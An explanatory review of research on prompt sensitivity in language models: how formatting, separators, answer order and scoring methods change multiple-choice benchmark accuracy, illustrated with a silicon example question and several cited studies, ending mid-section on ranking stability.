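# Sensitivity of language models to meaningless formatting and answer-order changes

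## What is changed in the prompt and how the effect is measured

A large language model computes a continuation of a piece of text, called the prompt. The continuation can depend on features of the prompt that carry no meaning for a human reader, such as a dash in place of a colon, an extra space, or the order in which a multiple-choice question lists its answers. Researchers call this prompt sensitivity. It matters in practice partly because multiple-choice tests are often used to rank models. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) found in *When Benchmarks are Targets* that reordering the choices, or changing how the model's answer was extracted, moved models by up to eight places in a ranking.

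Here is a test question, adapted from an example in *Mind the Gap* (2025), a paper on how testers extract answers from models:

```
Question: In what form does silicon mostly occur in nature?
A. Metallic element
B. Sulfide
C. Fluoride
D. Oxide
Answer:
```

The same question in another layout:

```
QUESTION - In what form does silicon mostly occur in nature?
A. Metallic element || B. Sulfide || C. Fluoride || D. Oxide
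ANSWER -
```

And in the first layout again, with the options reversed:

```
Question: In what form does silicon mostly occur in nature?
A. Oxide
B. Fluoride
C. Sulfide
D. Metallic element
Answer:
```

A careful reader treats all three versions as the same question, because capitals and dashes have no bearing on silicon and the right answer is always oxide. Oxide is option D in the first version and option A in the third, so a model that keeps its answer moves from D to A. If it answers D both times, it has changed its answer, because D no longer refers to oxide.

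Changing the answer order is not strictly meaningless when a question has an option like "All of the above", which makes little sense at the top of a list. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, found 78 questions with such an option in a sample of 1,140 from MMLU, a widely used test of four-option questions in 57 subjects.

### What the model computes

Before the model processes a prompt, software splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters, and replaces each with a number. Spacing can change the number. In Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, the letter D is token 35, but D with a space in front of it is token 423. The model has to learn from its training text that the two are related.

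Given the tokens $x_0, \dots, x_{n-1}$, the model computes the probability $P(x_n \mid x_0, \dots, x_{n-1})$ that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce a reply, the software picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats.

The model processes text from left to right, so its computation at each token can use earlier tokens but not later ones. When the answer options come before the question, the model processes them without the question. A person could then reread the options, but the model does not process them again. When *Mind the Gap* put the options first, the MMLU accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 fell from 61.5% to 44.5%. Left-to-right processing is a natural explanation for the drop, though the unusual layout may also account for part of it.

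Testers often put few-shot examples before the question. These are solved questions that show the layout and the kind of reply they want. MMLU tests customarily use five. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* noted in 2023 that two testing programs can use the same five examples in different orders.

How a model continues the silicon prompt also depends on its training. A base model, trained only to predict the next token, continues the document, so after five examples that each end in a letter, it is likely to produce a letter. An instruction-tuned model, trained further to follow requests, may open with a pleasantry. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes replies that begin with "Sure" and others that decline to answer. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, so its first token may reveal little about its final answer.

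### Two ways of scoring an answer

In likelihood scoring, the tester feeds the model the prompt up to "Answer:", compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token, and records the most probable letter, without having the model write a reply. In an invented example where D is correct, the model gives "The" a probability of 0.50, D 0.20, A 0.10, and B and C less. The tester records D, a correct answer, although a written reply would most likely have started with "The".

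The tester can also score the text of each option instead of its letter. An option $y$ may then run to several tokens, and its score is a sum, which Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, write as

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=0}^{m-1} \log P(y_i \mid x, y_0, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

An option's score is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, none of which is above zero, so long options tend to score lower simply for being long. Some testers divide by the number of tokens to correct for this. Such scoring choices can change results considerably. Hugging Face obtained an MMLU score of 63.6% for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA by comparing letters, and 48.8% by comparing letters together with the full text of the options, though the two prompts also differed slightly. Whether the token for an answer letter includes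 the preceding space also affects the score. *Mind the Gap* measured 63.9% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with the space and 61.5% without it.

In generated-answer scoring, the model writes a reply, and a rule, a person or another model then judges it. If the reply to the silicon question is "It mostly occurs as an oxide", a person marks it right, while a rule that searches for a letter may find none. Using a second model as judge helps, but Biderman and colleagues point out that this is circular, because the best automatic tools for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing are themselves language models.

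Scoring the first token and reading the written answer can give different results for the same model. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways the first token can be misleading. The reply may start with a word that isn't an option label, as in "I believe the answer is D", or with a token that only looks like one. For example, "A common form is the oxide" starts with an article, but likelihood scoring would count it as a choice of option A, metallic element. Wang and colleagues found that the first-token choice of the smallest Llama 2 chat model differed from its written answer on 51.4% of MMLU questions.

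Many companies that sell access to a model do not expose its token probabilities, so testers cannot always use likelihood scoring. Results on commercial models therefore come mostly from generated answers, while likelihood scoring is used mainly on open-weight models. When the two groups are compared, the effects of the scoring method can easily be mistaken for differences between the models.

### The four changes

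| Change | In the silicon prompt |
|---|---|
| Prompt format | "Question:" becomes "QUESTION -", or the options share one line |
| Example order | The same few-shot examples precede the question in another sequence |
| Option order | Oxide moves from fourth place to first |
| Option labels | A, B, C, D become W, X, Y, Z, and every option keeps its place |

The categories overlap more than the table suggests. Reversing the options under fixed labels changes both the position of oxide and its letter, so a model biased towards the top of the list and a model biased towards the letter A would produce the same results. To tell them apart, a researcher has to break the usual pairing, for instance by listing oxide first and labelling it D. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) treat a switch from letters to Roman numerals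 as a formatting change, but it also changes the labels. Otherwise their study isolates layout fairly well, because they varied separators, spacing, capitals and numbering but kept the wording of the field names, the few-shot examples and the order of those examples fixed.

Unlike formatting and answer-order changes, paraphrases and typing errors alter the wording. A paraphrase can shift the meaning a little, and a typo can produce another word. Many studies still group them with formatting changes. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) lists paraphrasing among "simple format changes", next to capitals and separators. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o paraphrase the original prompts into 12 templates that differ in the wording of the instruction, the labels and the way they ask for a reply, so their findings are about these changes in combination. Prompts in everyday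 use also combine differences in layout and wording. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* prints the templates that four public testing programs use for the same set of science questions. These templates differ both in layout, such as the brackets around the option letters, and in the wording of their instructions to the model.

Pooling would be harmless if all these changes had similar effects. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, measured them separately, and they do not. Their index takes $N$ versions of a prompt, $x_1, \dots, x_N$, with the model's replies $y_1, \dots, y_N$, and asks how far the probability of each reply moves when another version of the prompt takes the place of its own:

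$$d_{ij} = \frac{\left| \log P(y_j \mid x_i) - \log P(y_j \mid x_j) \right|}{L_j},$$

where $L_j$ is the length of reply $y_j$ in tokens. The index is the average of $d_{ij}$ over every pairing of a reply with a version other than its own, and then over all the questions. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on MMLU, the index was 1.12 for changes of template, 0.16 for paraphrases and 0.08 for spelling errors. On open-ended requests, paraphrases came out ahead of templates, 0.25 to 0.20. A study that pools the three will get a figure that depends on its recipe. One caution about the large template figure: the index compares exact strings, so a template that invites "(D)" where another invites "D" can raise it even if the model's choice never changes.

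### The measures

The most widely quoted measure is the spread. For equivalent prompts $p_1, \dots, p_n$, a set of questions $D$ and an accuracy $m$, Sclar and colleagues define it as

$$\text{spread} = \max_i m(p_i, D) - \min_i m(p_i, D).$$

The spread in scores depends only on the best and worst prompts, and it can grow but not shrink as a researcher tries more prompts. A spread over ten formats is therefore a lower bound on the spread over all the formats people might use, and it is not comparable with a spread over 300 formats.

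The standard deviation over prompts uses every score and is less affected by one bad prompt than the range is. Each measure limits the possible values of the other, so comparing them can reveal errors. Hua and colleagues report that one model's accuracy varied by 0.17 over their 12 templates, with a standard deviation of 0.005. Twelve numbers that span 0.17 have a standard deviation of at least 0.035, even if ten of them are exactly midway between the lowest and highest, so at least one of the reported figures is wrong. Their detailed results agree with the small deviation, so the range is probably a misprint, and 0.017 would fit.

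Both measures share a deeper limitation, which a small example brings out. A model answers ten questions in two option orders:

| Questions | First order | Second order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | right | wrong |
| 4 to 7 | right | right |
| 8 to 10 | wrong | right |

Suppose a model answers ten multiple-choice questions with the options in two different orders and scores 70% each time. The spread and standard deviation of its scores are both zero, but as many as six of its answers, or none, could have switched between right and wrong. *Mind the Gap* reports that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has an accuracy of 61.47% with the options in their original order and an average of 61.53% when they are reordered. Its answers to individual questions could still be very steady or very unsteady.

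The flip rate measures unsteadiness directly, as the share of questions on which the model's answer changes between equivalent prompts. In the example it is 60%. Definitions differ when there are more than two prompts. Hanna and Feng rotate the options through every starting position and count a question as flipped unless the model picks the same option content every time. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) uses the share of prompt pairs that disagree. If one of four prompts gets a different answer from the other three, the first rule scores the question as a full flip and the second as half a flip, because three of the six pairs disagree.

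In Hanna and Feng's results, GPT-4.1 mini, a small commercial model from 2025, answered 81.84% of the MMLU questions correctly and changed its answer on 20.26% of them. A flip rate also counts switches from one wrong answer to another, which accuracy doesn't measure. Chatterjee and colleagues criticize accuracy-based measures because they give the same score to a model that repeats one mistake and a model that makes a new mistake each time. The flip rate, however, misses changes in probability that leave the top answer the same. For example, a model's probability for oxide can fall from 0.9 to 0.4 without a flip, as long as oxide remains the most likely answer.

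The flip rate also doesn't show whether a model favors certain answer positions, so Hanna and Feng calculate the model's accuracy for each position of the right answer and take the standard deviation of those accuracies. Claude Haiku 4.5, another small commercial model, flipped on 22.54% of questions, but its standard deviation was only 0.42 percentage points. Although its answers often changed with the order, it was about equally accurate wherever the right answer appeared.

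Worst-case accuracy is a model's accuracy when the prompt is the least favourable in the set. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a worst case of 9.38% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, 45.48 points below its best, from a 2024 study by Cao and colleagues. However, the term is used for two quantities. One is the accuracy of the single worst prompt, which is 70% in the ten-question example. The other uses the worst prompt for each question separately, which gives 40% in the example because only questions 4 to 7 are right in both orders. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, take the second approach, using the correct answer to look for the worst and best order for each question. In the example, their method gives a gap of 60 points although the spread is zero, so their reported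 gaps of up to 75 points should not be read as spreads.

All of these numbers should be compared with how much scores vary when the same prompt is rerun. If the software picks tokens at random, the same prompt can score differently on two runs, so the gap between the highest and lowest of several scores is above zero even if the prompts make no difference. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, on 198 difficult science questions with several prompts and degrees of randomness. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant, and reruns of one unchanged setup varied about as much.

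### Four explanations

Researchers have offered four explanations for why the answers change. The first is that models learn from text in which layout and content occur together, so formatting influences their answers just as the words do. The second is that most of the effect comes from the testing method, because likelihood scoring or a rigid rule fails to recognise answers that are substantially the same. The third, the bias account, is that the model has the right answer available, but a preference for a letter or a position in the list overrides it when the model chooses. The fourth, the uncertainty account, is that the model has a settled answer to most questions, and order changes the choice only when two or three options are nearly tied.

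More than one of these explanations can be true at once, but they differ on several questions. The first is whether the order of the few-shot examples matters. Reordering them leaves every option with the same letter and position, so a preference for certain letters or positions could not explain an effect on its own. The answer also bears on what a model learns from a prompt. The second question is whether answer order sways people too. If it does, the effect is weaker evidence of something peculiar to next-token prediction. The third is whether the effect shrinks as models grow larger and reason before they answer. If uncertainty causes the flips, they should become rarer as models become more confident in their answers, but a model that treats layout as information may remain sensitive to it. The last question is whether the effect can be removed and, if so, whether accuracy rises. A correction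 that turns wrong answers into right ones suggests that the right answers were already available to the model, while one that makes answers consistent without changing accuracy looks more like a new way of breaking ties.

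## The view that formatting is part of what the model decides on

The first explanation is that next-token prediction teaches models to use formatting. The training task does not separate content from decoration, and no step of the computation strips out colons and line breaks before the model processes the question. Removing them would make predictions worse, because layout in ordinary text is correlated with what follows. Options with bracketed letters suggest an exam paper, while a question typed in capitals without punctuation more likely comes from a forum, where the reply may be a joke or a mistake.

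The idea can be written as a sum over the kinds of document $s$ that a prompt $x$ might come from:

$$P(x_n \mid x) = \sum_s P(s \mid x)\, P(x_n \mid s, x).$$

Suppose the silicon question could come only from an answer key, where the right letter follows with probability 0.9, or from a pupil's worksheet, where it follows with probability 0.5. If the layout makes the answer key 80% likely, the model gives the right letter a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. If another layout makes the answer key 30% likely, that probability falls to 0.62, although the question and the model's knowledge of silicon are unchanged. On this view, sensitivity to layout follows from competent prediction of text, and it is a defect only because the user wants the right answer rather than a likely continuation.

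If this view is right, changing the layout should change accuracy on many tasks, and the model should still contain information about the layout when it produces its answer. Sclar and colleagues looked for both in 2023.

### The FormatSpread experiments

To get prompts that differ only in layout, Sclar and colleagues wrote a grammar, a set of rules that generates every allowed format. Its basic unit is a field, made up of a name such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. Other rules join fields with a line break, a comma or a pair of vertical bars, and build lists whose items have a numbering style (1, A, a, Roman numerals) and a wrapper such as round brackets. Two formats count as equivalent if they have the same structure and the same field names, ignoring capitalization, so the grammar can turn "Passage: … Answer:" into "PASSAGE - … || ANSWER -" but not into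 "Text: … Reply:". When the option labels change from A and B to I and II, any mention of them in the instruction changes too. Some of the formats are still odd, and the researchers concede that people would seldom write a separator like "::".

Testing 320 formats on 1,000 questions takes 320,000 evaluations for a single task. FormatSpread, the group's search tool, gets by with fewer by using Thompson sampling, a method for dividing a limited number of trials among many candidates. For each format the program keeps a probability distribution over its true accuracy. All the distributions start out centred on the accuracy of the task's original format, and they start out wide. If that accuracy is 50%, the starting distribution has the weight of ten imaginary questions, five of them right. The program then repeats three steps:

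1. It draws one random value from every format's distribution.
2. It tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions.
3. It adds the right and wrong answers to that format's distribution, which becomes narrower.

Formats that do well get more tests, but a format with few tests still has a wide distribution, so it sometimes produces the highest draw and gets tested again. Half the budget goes to finding the best format and half to finding the worst, for which the search picks the lowest draw instead of the highest. With 51,200 evaluations, about a sixth of the full number, the search came within 1 accuracy point of the true spread, while dividing the same budget evenly among the formats came within 4 points.

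The researchers took 53 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of language tasks with instructions written by people. In 19 of them the model chooses among listed options, and in 34 it sorts texts into categories. The models, all from 2022 and 2023, were Llama 2 in three sizes, the 7-billion-parameter Falcon with and without instruction tuning, and GPT-3.5. The main results, in accuracy points, were these:

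| Models | Formats per task | Scoring | Median spread | Largest spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 and Falcon | 10 | Likelihood | 7.5 | 76 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 320 | Likelihood | 17.1 | 87.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 320 | Generated answer | 6.4 | 56.2 |

The median spread was 7.5 points, but on a fifth of the tasks, ten random formats produced a spread of at least 15 points in every Llama 2 setting. The choice of format could also change which model scored higher. When one of the two larger Llama 2 models beat the other by at least 2 points in one format, there was a 14% chance that it lost by at least 2 points in another. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant.

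Scoring the written replies instead gave larger spreads, with medians between 12 and 28 points depending on the model, partly because the models often failed to give any valid answer in some formats. For the Falcon models, accuracy closely tracked the share of replies that matched one of the permitted answers, with correlations above 0.93. The correlations were weaker for the two smaller Llama 2 models, between 0.64 and 0.76. This fits the idea that layout is evidence about what text comes next, since some layouts evidently made a valid answer a less likely continuation. The spreads therefore reflect how often the models answered in the expected form as well as their ability to answer correctly.

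### Two colons

The best-known case in the study is a task with the catalogue number task280. The model reads a short passage and has to decide whether the stereotype in it, or the reversal of a stereotype, concerns gender, profession, race or religion. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 saw one solved example and then the new passage in this format:

```
passage:<text>
answer:
```

Its accuracy was 4.3%. With spaces in place of the two colons, it was 82.6%:

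```
passage <text>
answer 
```

A model that picked one of the four categories at random would score about 25%, so with a score of 4.3% the errors must be systematic. The model may give nearly every passage the same category. If religion were the right answer for 4% of the passages, for example, a model that always ranked religion first would score 4%. This could happen if the model copied the answer from the one solved example, which was the same in every prompt. Alternatively, the model may distinguish between the passages but attach the wrong category to them. The low score alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

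The study's largest spread in accuracy between formats, 87.6 points, comes from task214, which gives the model a title, several sentences and two choices. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 was right 92% of the time in its best format and 4% in its worst. If each choice is right about half the time, a model that always gave the same answer would score about 50%. To get 96% of the questions wrong, the model has to distinguish the right choice from the wrong one and consistently pick the wrong one, as a person would after misreading the instruction as asking for the opposite. The layout seems to have changed which task the model carried out without impairing its understanding of the material.

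The accuracies of 4.3% with colons and 82.6% without them come from likelihood scoring. When Sclar and colleagues scored the model's written replies instead, the order reversed, with 61.2% accuracy with colons and 33.2% without. If both methods covered the same passages, then with colons the model wrote the right category on more than half of them even though likelihood scoring ranked another category first. The colons therefore did not simply make the model worse at the task. Much of the 78-point gap comes from the scoring method, which the second explanation treats as the main cause.

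### Small edits without a smooth pattern

Sclar and colleagues tested whether one could find good formats by making one small improvement after another, as would be possible if each colon or capital added or removed a fixed amount of accuracy. For each of 24 tasks, they sampled 300 chains of three formats, each one edit away from the last, and counted how often accuracy rose twice or fell twice. This happened in 32.4% of the chains for multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% for the others.

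Three unrelated numbers can come in six orders, two of which rise or fall throughout, so chance predicts 33.3%. If edits had fixed effects that added up, and the two edits in a chain concerned different features, the direction of the first change would not predict the direction of the second, and about half the chains would go the same way twice. The observed third suggests that the effect of an edit depends on the rest of the format. Noise accounts for some of this, however. Each accuracy came from only 250 questions, and most single edits changed accuracy by less than 5 points, so chance differences could hide many small regular effects.

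A few formatting features affected accuracy on their own. For 31 tasks, the researchers tried 500 random formats on the smallest Llama 2 model and grouped the accuracies by one feature at a time. The table gives the share of tasks on which at least two variants of a feature had clearly different accuracies, meaning that the middle halves of the two groups did not overlap. For the last column, almost the whole range of each group had to be separate from the other's.

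| Feature | Middle halves apart | Almost whole ranges apart |
|---|---|---|
| Numbering style | 45% | 10% |
| Separator after a field name | 43% | 22% |
| Spacing between fields | 29% | 1% |
| Capitals | 3% | 0% |
| Brackets around item numbers | 0% | 0% |

Numbering style also changes the option labels, so its high figure may partly reflect label bias. Label bias can't explain the figure for separators, but the grammar includes more variants of separators than of capitalization, so separators have more chances to produce a pair that differs.

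No format was good for every model. When one format beat another on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, it also did so on the 13-billion-parameter version only 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Many pairs must have been nearly tied, which pushes the figure towards 50%. Still, we would expect two sizes of the same model to agree more often if some formats were simply clearer than others.

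### Reading the format from the model's internal state

A language model has a hidden state for each token, a long list of numbers that every layer updates. It computes its next-token probabilities from the final hidden state of the last token in the prompt. For each of 31 tasks, Sclar and colleagues collected these final states from the smallest Llama 2 model, using 1,000 questions in each of ten formats. They reduced each state from 4,096 numbers to 100, keeping the directions in which the states varied most. They then trained a separate classifier to identify the format from these numbers, using 800 questions per format. On the other 200, it was right at least 98% of the time on every task.

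This is direct evidence that the model retains the prompt's layout. If it had reduced the prompt to the question and its likely answer by the final layer, the format could not have been recovered from that layer's states. Retaining the layout helps the model predict text, because the next example after an answer would have to follow the same layout.

This result is somewhat weaker than it sounds. The classifier uses the hidden state of the last token, which is a colon in some formats and a dash or line break in others, so it may have needed little more than that character to distinguish formats with different endings. A classifier can also find information that has no effect on the answer, so the researchers checked whether formats that were easier to tell apart also differed more in accuracy. Using only the two strongest directions, they found a correlation of 0.42 between the classifier's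 success and the accuracy spread with one solved example, and 0.56 with five. These moderate correlations suggest that at least some of the stored layout information affects the answer.

### Why a space is more than a space

Part of the effect arises in tokenization, before the model computes anything. A space in front of the letter D changes its token. Similarly, replacing the space before a word with a line break or a bracket usually changes the word's token, and putting a word in capitals may split it into several tokens. A change that looks small on the page can therefore replace several of the numbers the model receives.

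*Mind the Gap* isolates one such case, the space between "Answer:" and the letter. Scoring the letter together with its space raised accuracy on MMLU by 0.1 to 2.5 points in all 15 models, although the gain was not statistically significant in 2 of them. On another test, HellaSwag, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 gained more than 11 points. Each letter in the list of options starts a line with no space before it, so the bare letter matches the list exactly, but text after a colon normally continues with a space. The models were more accurate when the space was included, as one would expect if they rely on patterns in their training text.

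Labelling the answer options with numbers instead of letters provides a natural control. Llama 3.1's tokeniser always splits a space from a following digit, so the final token is the same whether or not the tester puts the space in the prompt. *Mind the Gap* reports that the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 62.21% both ways with numbers, but differed by about 2.5 points with letters. When the model reasoned in writing before answering, the gain shrank to half a point, which was not significant.

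### Familiar prompts

If models rely on the habits of their training text, prompts that resemble that text should work better. Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, tested this for the wording of prompts. They could not simply count how often a prompt occurred in the training data. Of their 108 prompts for one news-sorting task, only 9 appeared there word for word. They used perplexity instead, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) defines it as the exponentiated average negative log-likelihood, which for $n$ tokens is

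$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right).$$

If a model gives the tokens of a two-token text probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the model.

The researchers wrote a few prompts for each task and used GPT-3 and a translation program to turn them into about a hundred paraphrases. On the news task, the 175-billion-parameter OPT model scored 40.9% with "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% with "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" Across all the prompts for this task, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy was −0.77, meaning that more predictable prompts tended to score higher. The correlation was also negative for translating single words in every language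 they tried. But for judging whether sentences are grammatical, OPT's correlation was only −0.04, and for film reviews it was positive, at 0.14. Choosing the most predictable prompts raised average accuracy by 1.8 points for OPT and 2.3 for Bloom, another large model.

The link exists for some tasks, but familiarity may not be the cause. The better news prompt also explicitly asks for a label, which is what was scored. Perplexity over a whole prompt also combines the contributions of all its tokens. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* addresses this by calculating what proportion of the difference in perplexity between two prompts comes from the tokens that ought to matter. The same calculation for separators would show whether the perplexity comes from the layout itself or only from the words around it.

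Gonen and colleagues varied wording, not layout, so their result supports the first explanation only by analogy. The FormatSpread results make that analogy look doubtful. If familiar layouts worked better, models trained on similar text should do better with the same formats, but the two Llama 2 models did better with the same format in only 57% of pairs.

### The model as a function of the prompt

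Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, give the first explanation a mathematical form. They treat the part of the model above a given layer as a smooth function. Its input is the hidden state $h$ at that layer, and its output is the log-probability $\log \pi(y \mid h)$ of a particular next token $y$, usually the right answer. Two equivalent prompts produce the states $h_0$ and $h_1$, which differ by $\Delta h = h_1 - h_0$. For a small difference, a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curve by its tangent, gives

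$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid h) \approx \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)^{\top} \Delta h.$$

The gradient $\nabla_h$ records how strongly the log-probability responds to a change in each number of the hidden state. Since a product of this kind can never exceed the product of the two lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), it follows that, approximately,

$$|\Delta \log \pi(y \mid h)| \le \|\nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)\| \cdot \|\Delta h\|.$$

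Liu and Chu found that equivalent prompts moved apart as language models processed them. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the distance between them, $\|\Delta h\|$, grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient became smaller along the way, but not by enough to stop the bound from rising. The pattern held in all 11 models they tried, none of them larger than 4 billion parameters. If the models had brought equivalent prompts together instead, $\|\Delta h\|$ would have shrunk from layer to layer, and the answers would have had to agree. Image classifiers do something like this. In a network that Liu and Chu trained to sort photographs, pictures of the same kind of object moved closer together over most of the layers.

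They also ran one prompt, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the state from the equivalent prompt, and let the model continue. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5, the average difference in log-probability was 2.49 without this intervention. It fell to 1.66 when they replaced the state a quarter of the way through the layers, to 1.06 halfway through, and to 0.73 three quarters of the way through.

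This is a convincing account of where the difference travels, but it doesn't fully explain why the answers change. A high bound allows a large change but doesn't guarantee one. For example, if the gradient is (3, 0) and the difference between the states is (0, 4), the bound is 12 but the actual change is 0. The expansion also assumes that the difference is small, and a distance of 70 may not be. The intervention was also partly guaranteed to work, because copying the last state in the last layer would make the two outputs identical.

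The contrast with image classifiers is not quite fair either. For the photographs, Liu and Chu scaled all the states to the same length before measuring distances, but for the language models they used raw distances, which also grow if the states get longer from layer to layer. A better test would be whether equivalent prompts end up closer to each other than prompts with different questions do. If they do, the model is grouping them by meaning, even while the raw distances grow.

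Distance may also not be a good proxy for sensitivity. In most of their comparisons, typing errors moved the hidden states furthest, followed by changes of spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by paraphrases. But in Chatterjee and colleagues' MMLU results, spelling errors had about half the effect of paraphrases. These results don't contradict each other, because the models and tasks differ, but a change that moves the hidden states far need not change the answer much. The paper that measured distance also reports opposite results in its main text and appendix for one comparison, between replacing words in a template and shifting their positions.

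### What a maximum minus a minimum can show

Studies of format sensitivity mainly report the spread between a model's highest and lowest scores, which tends to grow as researchers try more formats. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 formats to 20 would raise the spread by at least 5 points on about 17% of their tasks. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected spread is about 3.1 standard deviations with 10 formats and about 5.8 with 320, so the same model can appear almost twice as sensitive when more formats are tested. GPT-3.5's median spread of 6.4 points over 320 formats therefore indicates a much steadier model than the other models' median of 7.5 over 10 formats. The standard deviation is closer to what a user risks by choosing a format without testing it. For the smallest Llama 2 model, it was about 4 points on a typical task over 500 formats.

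A single bad choice can also produce most of a spread. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates the few-shot examples, trying 30 punctuation marks and symbols. On MMLU, the gap between the best and worst characters ranged from 18.3 to 29.4 points for three open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For GPT-4o it was 45.6 points, from 78.6% with "@" to 33.0% with a question mark. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% across all the characters, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, and the question mark alone accounts for over half of the variance. A question mark directly after an answer is also arguably meaningful, since it can be read as doubt about the answer.

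These objections reduce the size of the effect but don't remove it. A standard deviation of nearly 6 points from changing one character is still large for a test on which developers compete over smaller margins. Two other results from Su and colleagues fit the first explanation well. Naming the separator in the prompt made the models less sensitive to it, as expected if the separator had left them uncertain about the structure of the text. In a task where the model had to look up a word in a list of examples, better separators were associated with more attention (the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens) to the relevant entries.

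### Using the layout without ignoring the question

One possible interpretation is that a model whose answers depend on colons does not really process the question. The strongest result in favour of this view comes from Liu and Chu, who measured how much of the variation in a model's raw score for the next token came from the template and how much from the question. The template accounted for more in 9 of their 11 models.

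That comparison is weaker evidence about how a model chooses an answer than it seems. Some of the 12 templates end with "Answer:", and others stop after the last option. Whatever the question, a letter is a much more natural next token after "Answer:" than after a finished list, so changing the template can raise or lower the scores of all four letters together. Such a shift produces a lot of variation without changing the ranking of A, B, C and D.

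The FormatSpread results support the same conclusion. Within a single format, every passage in task280 has the same layout, so a model that sorts 82.6% of them correctly can only be telling them apart by their content.

Both facts fit a simple picture in which the effects of the question and the layout are added together. Suppose the question gives "oxide" a lead of 3 units over the next option, and the layout adds or subtracts up to 1 unit. The model then answers "oxide" in every format, although its probabilities vary. If the question gives a lead of only 0.5, the layout can reverse the answer. The model uses the question in the same way in both cases, but the second question gives it weaker evidence. The systematic errors in task214 do not fit this picture, because the layout reversed answers that the model could evidently tell apart. Explaining such errors requires the first explanation's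 stronger claim, that the layout affects how the model interprets the task.

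## The view that the scoring method creates most of the effect

A model can lose a mark by picking the wrong option or by giving the right answer in words the scorer does not accept. According to the second explanation, unaccepted wording accounts for most of the reported sensitivity to format. For example, if a model replies "D" to one layout of the silicon question and writes a full sentence about oxide for another, a rule that looks for a letter accepts only the first reply, although both give the same answer.

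A little arithmetic shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability $a$ in every format, and the scorer can read a share $r_f$ of its replies in format $f$. If the readable replies are neither better nor worse than the rest,

$$\text{measured accuracy}_f = r_f \times a.$$

With $a = 0.85$, a format in which 98% of replies are readable scores 83%, and one in which 40% are readable scores 34%. The spread is 49 points, although no answer has changed.

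Likelihood scoring can fail in a similar way. If the model would almost certainly start its reply with some other word, the four answer letters share the little remaining probability, and which letter scores highest may depend more on the punctuation before it than on the question.

This explanation is easy to test by keeping the models and prompts the same and replacing only the scorer. If the explanation is right, most of the variation between formats should disappear. Average accuracy should also rise, because a better scorer counts correct answers that the old one missed.

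### The same prompts with a model as judge

Hua and colleagues ran this test on seven models. Four were open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2, Gemma 2 and Ministral), and three were small commercial models (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Three of the six benchmarks were multiple-choice: ARC-Challenge and OpenbookQA on school science, and GPQA Diamond on graduate-level science. The other three asked for free-form answers about stories (NarrativeQA), mathematics (MATH) and short facts (SimpleQA). Each benchmark had 12 templates. The models always produced their most probable token, so random sampling did not affect the results.

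The researchers first scored the answers with conventional methods. For the multiple-choice tests they used likelihood scoring, which they could apply only to the four open models. For NarrativeQA they used a rule that counts the words a reply shares with the reference answer, so "Fifty years" gets half marks if the reference is "50 years". Then they gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and asked it whether the two answers matched.

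On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy under likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge's scoring, it averaged 90.3%, with a standard deviation of about half a point.

Under likelihood scoring, several templates must have scored far below the best one, because a single bad template among 12 would have produced a standard deviation of only about 18 points. The lowest score, 25%, is what a model would get by guessing among four options. Hua and colleagues mention that switching the option labels from letters to numbers completely reversed the ranking of the four open models on this test. Four of the 12 templates number the options, so those templates probably caused the low scores, though the published averages aren't enough to confirm it.

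To measure how stable the rankings were, the researchers ranked the $K$ models under each template and computed Spearman's correlation for every pair of templates:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6D}{K^3 - K}.$$

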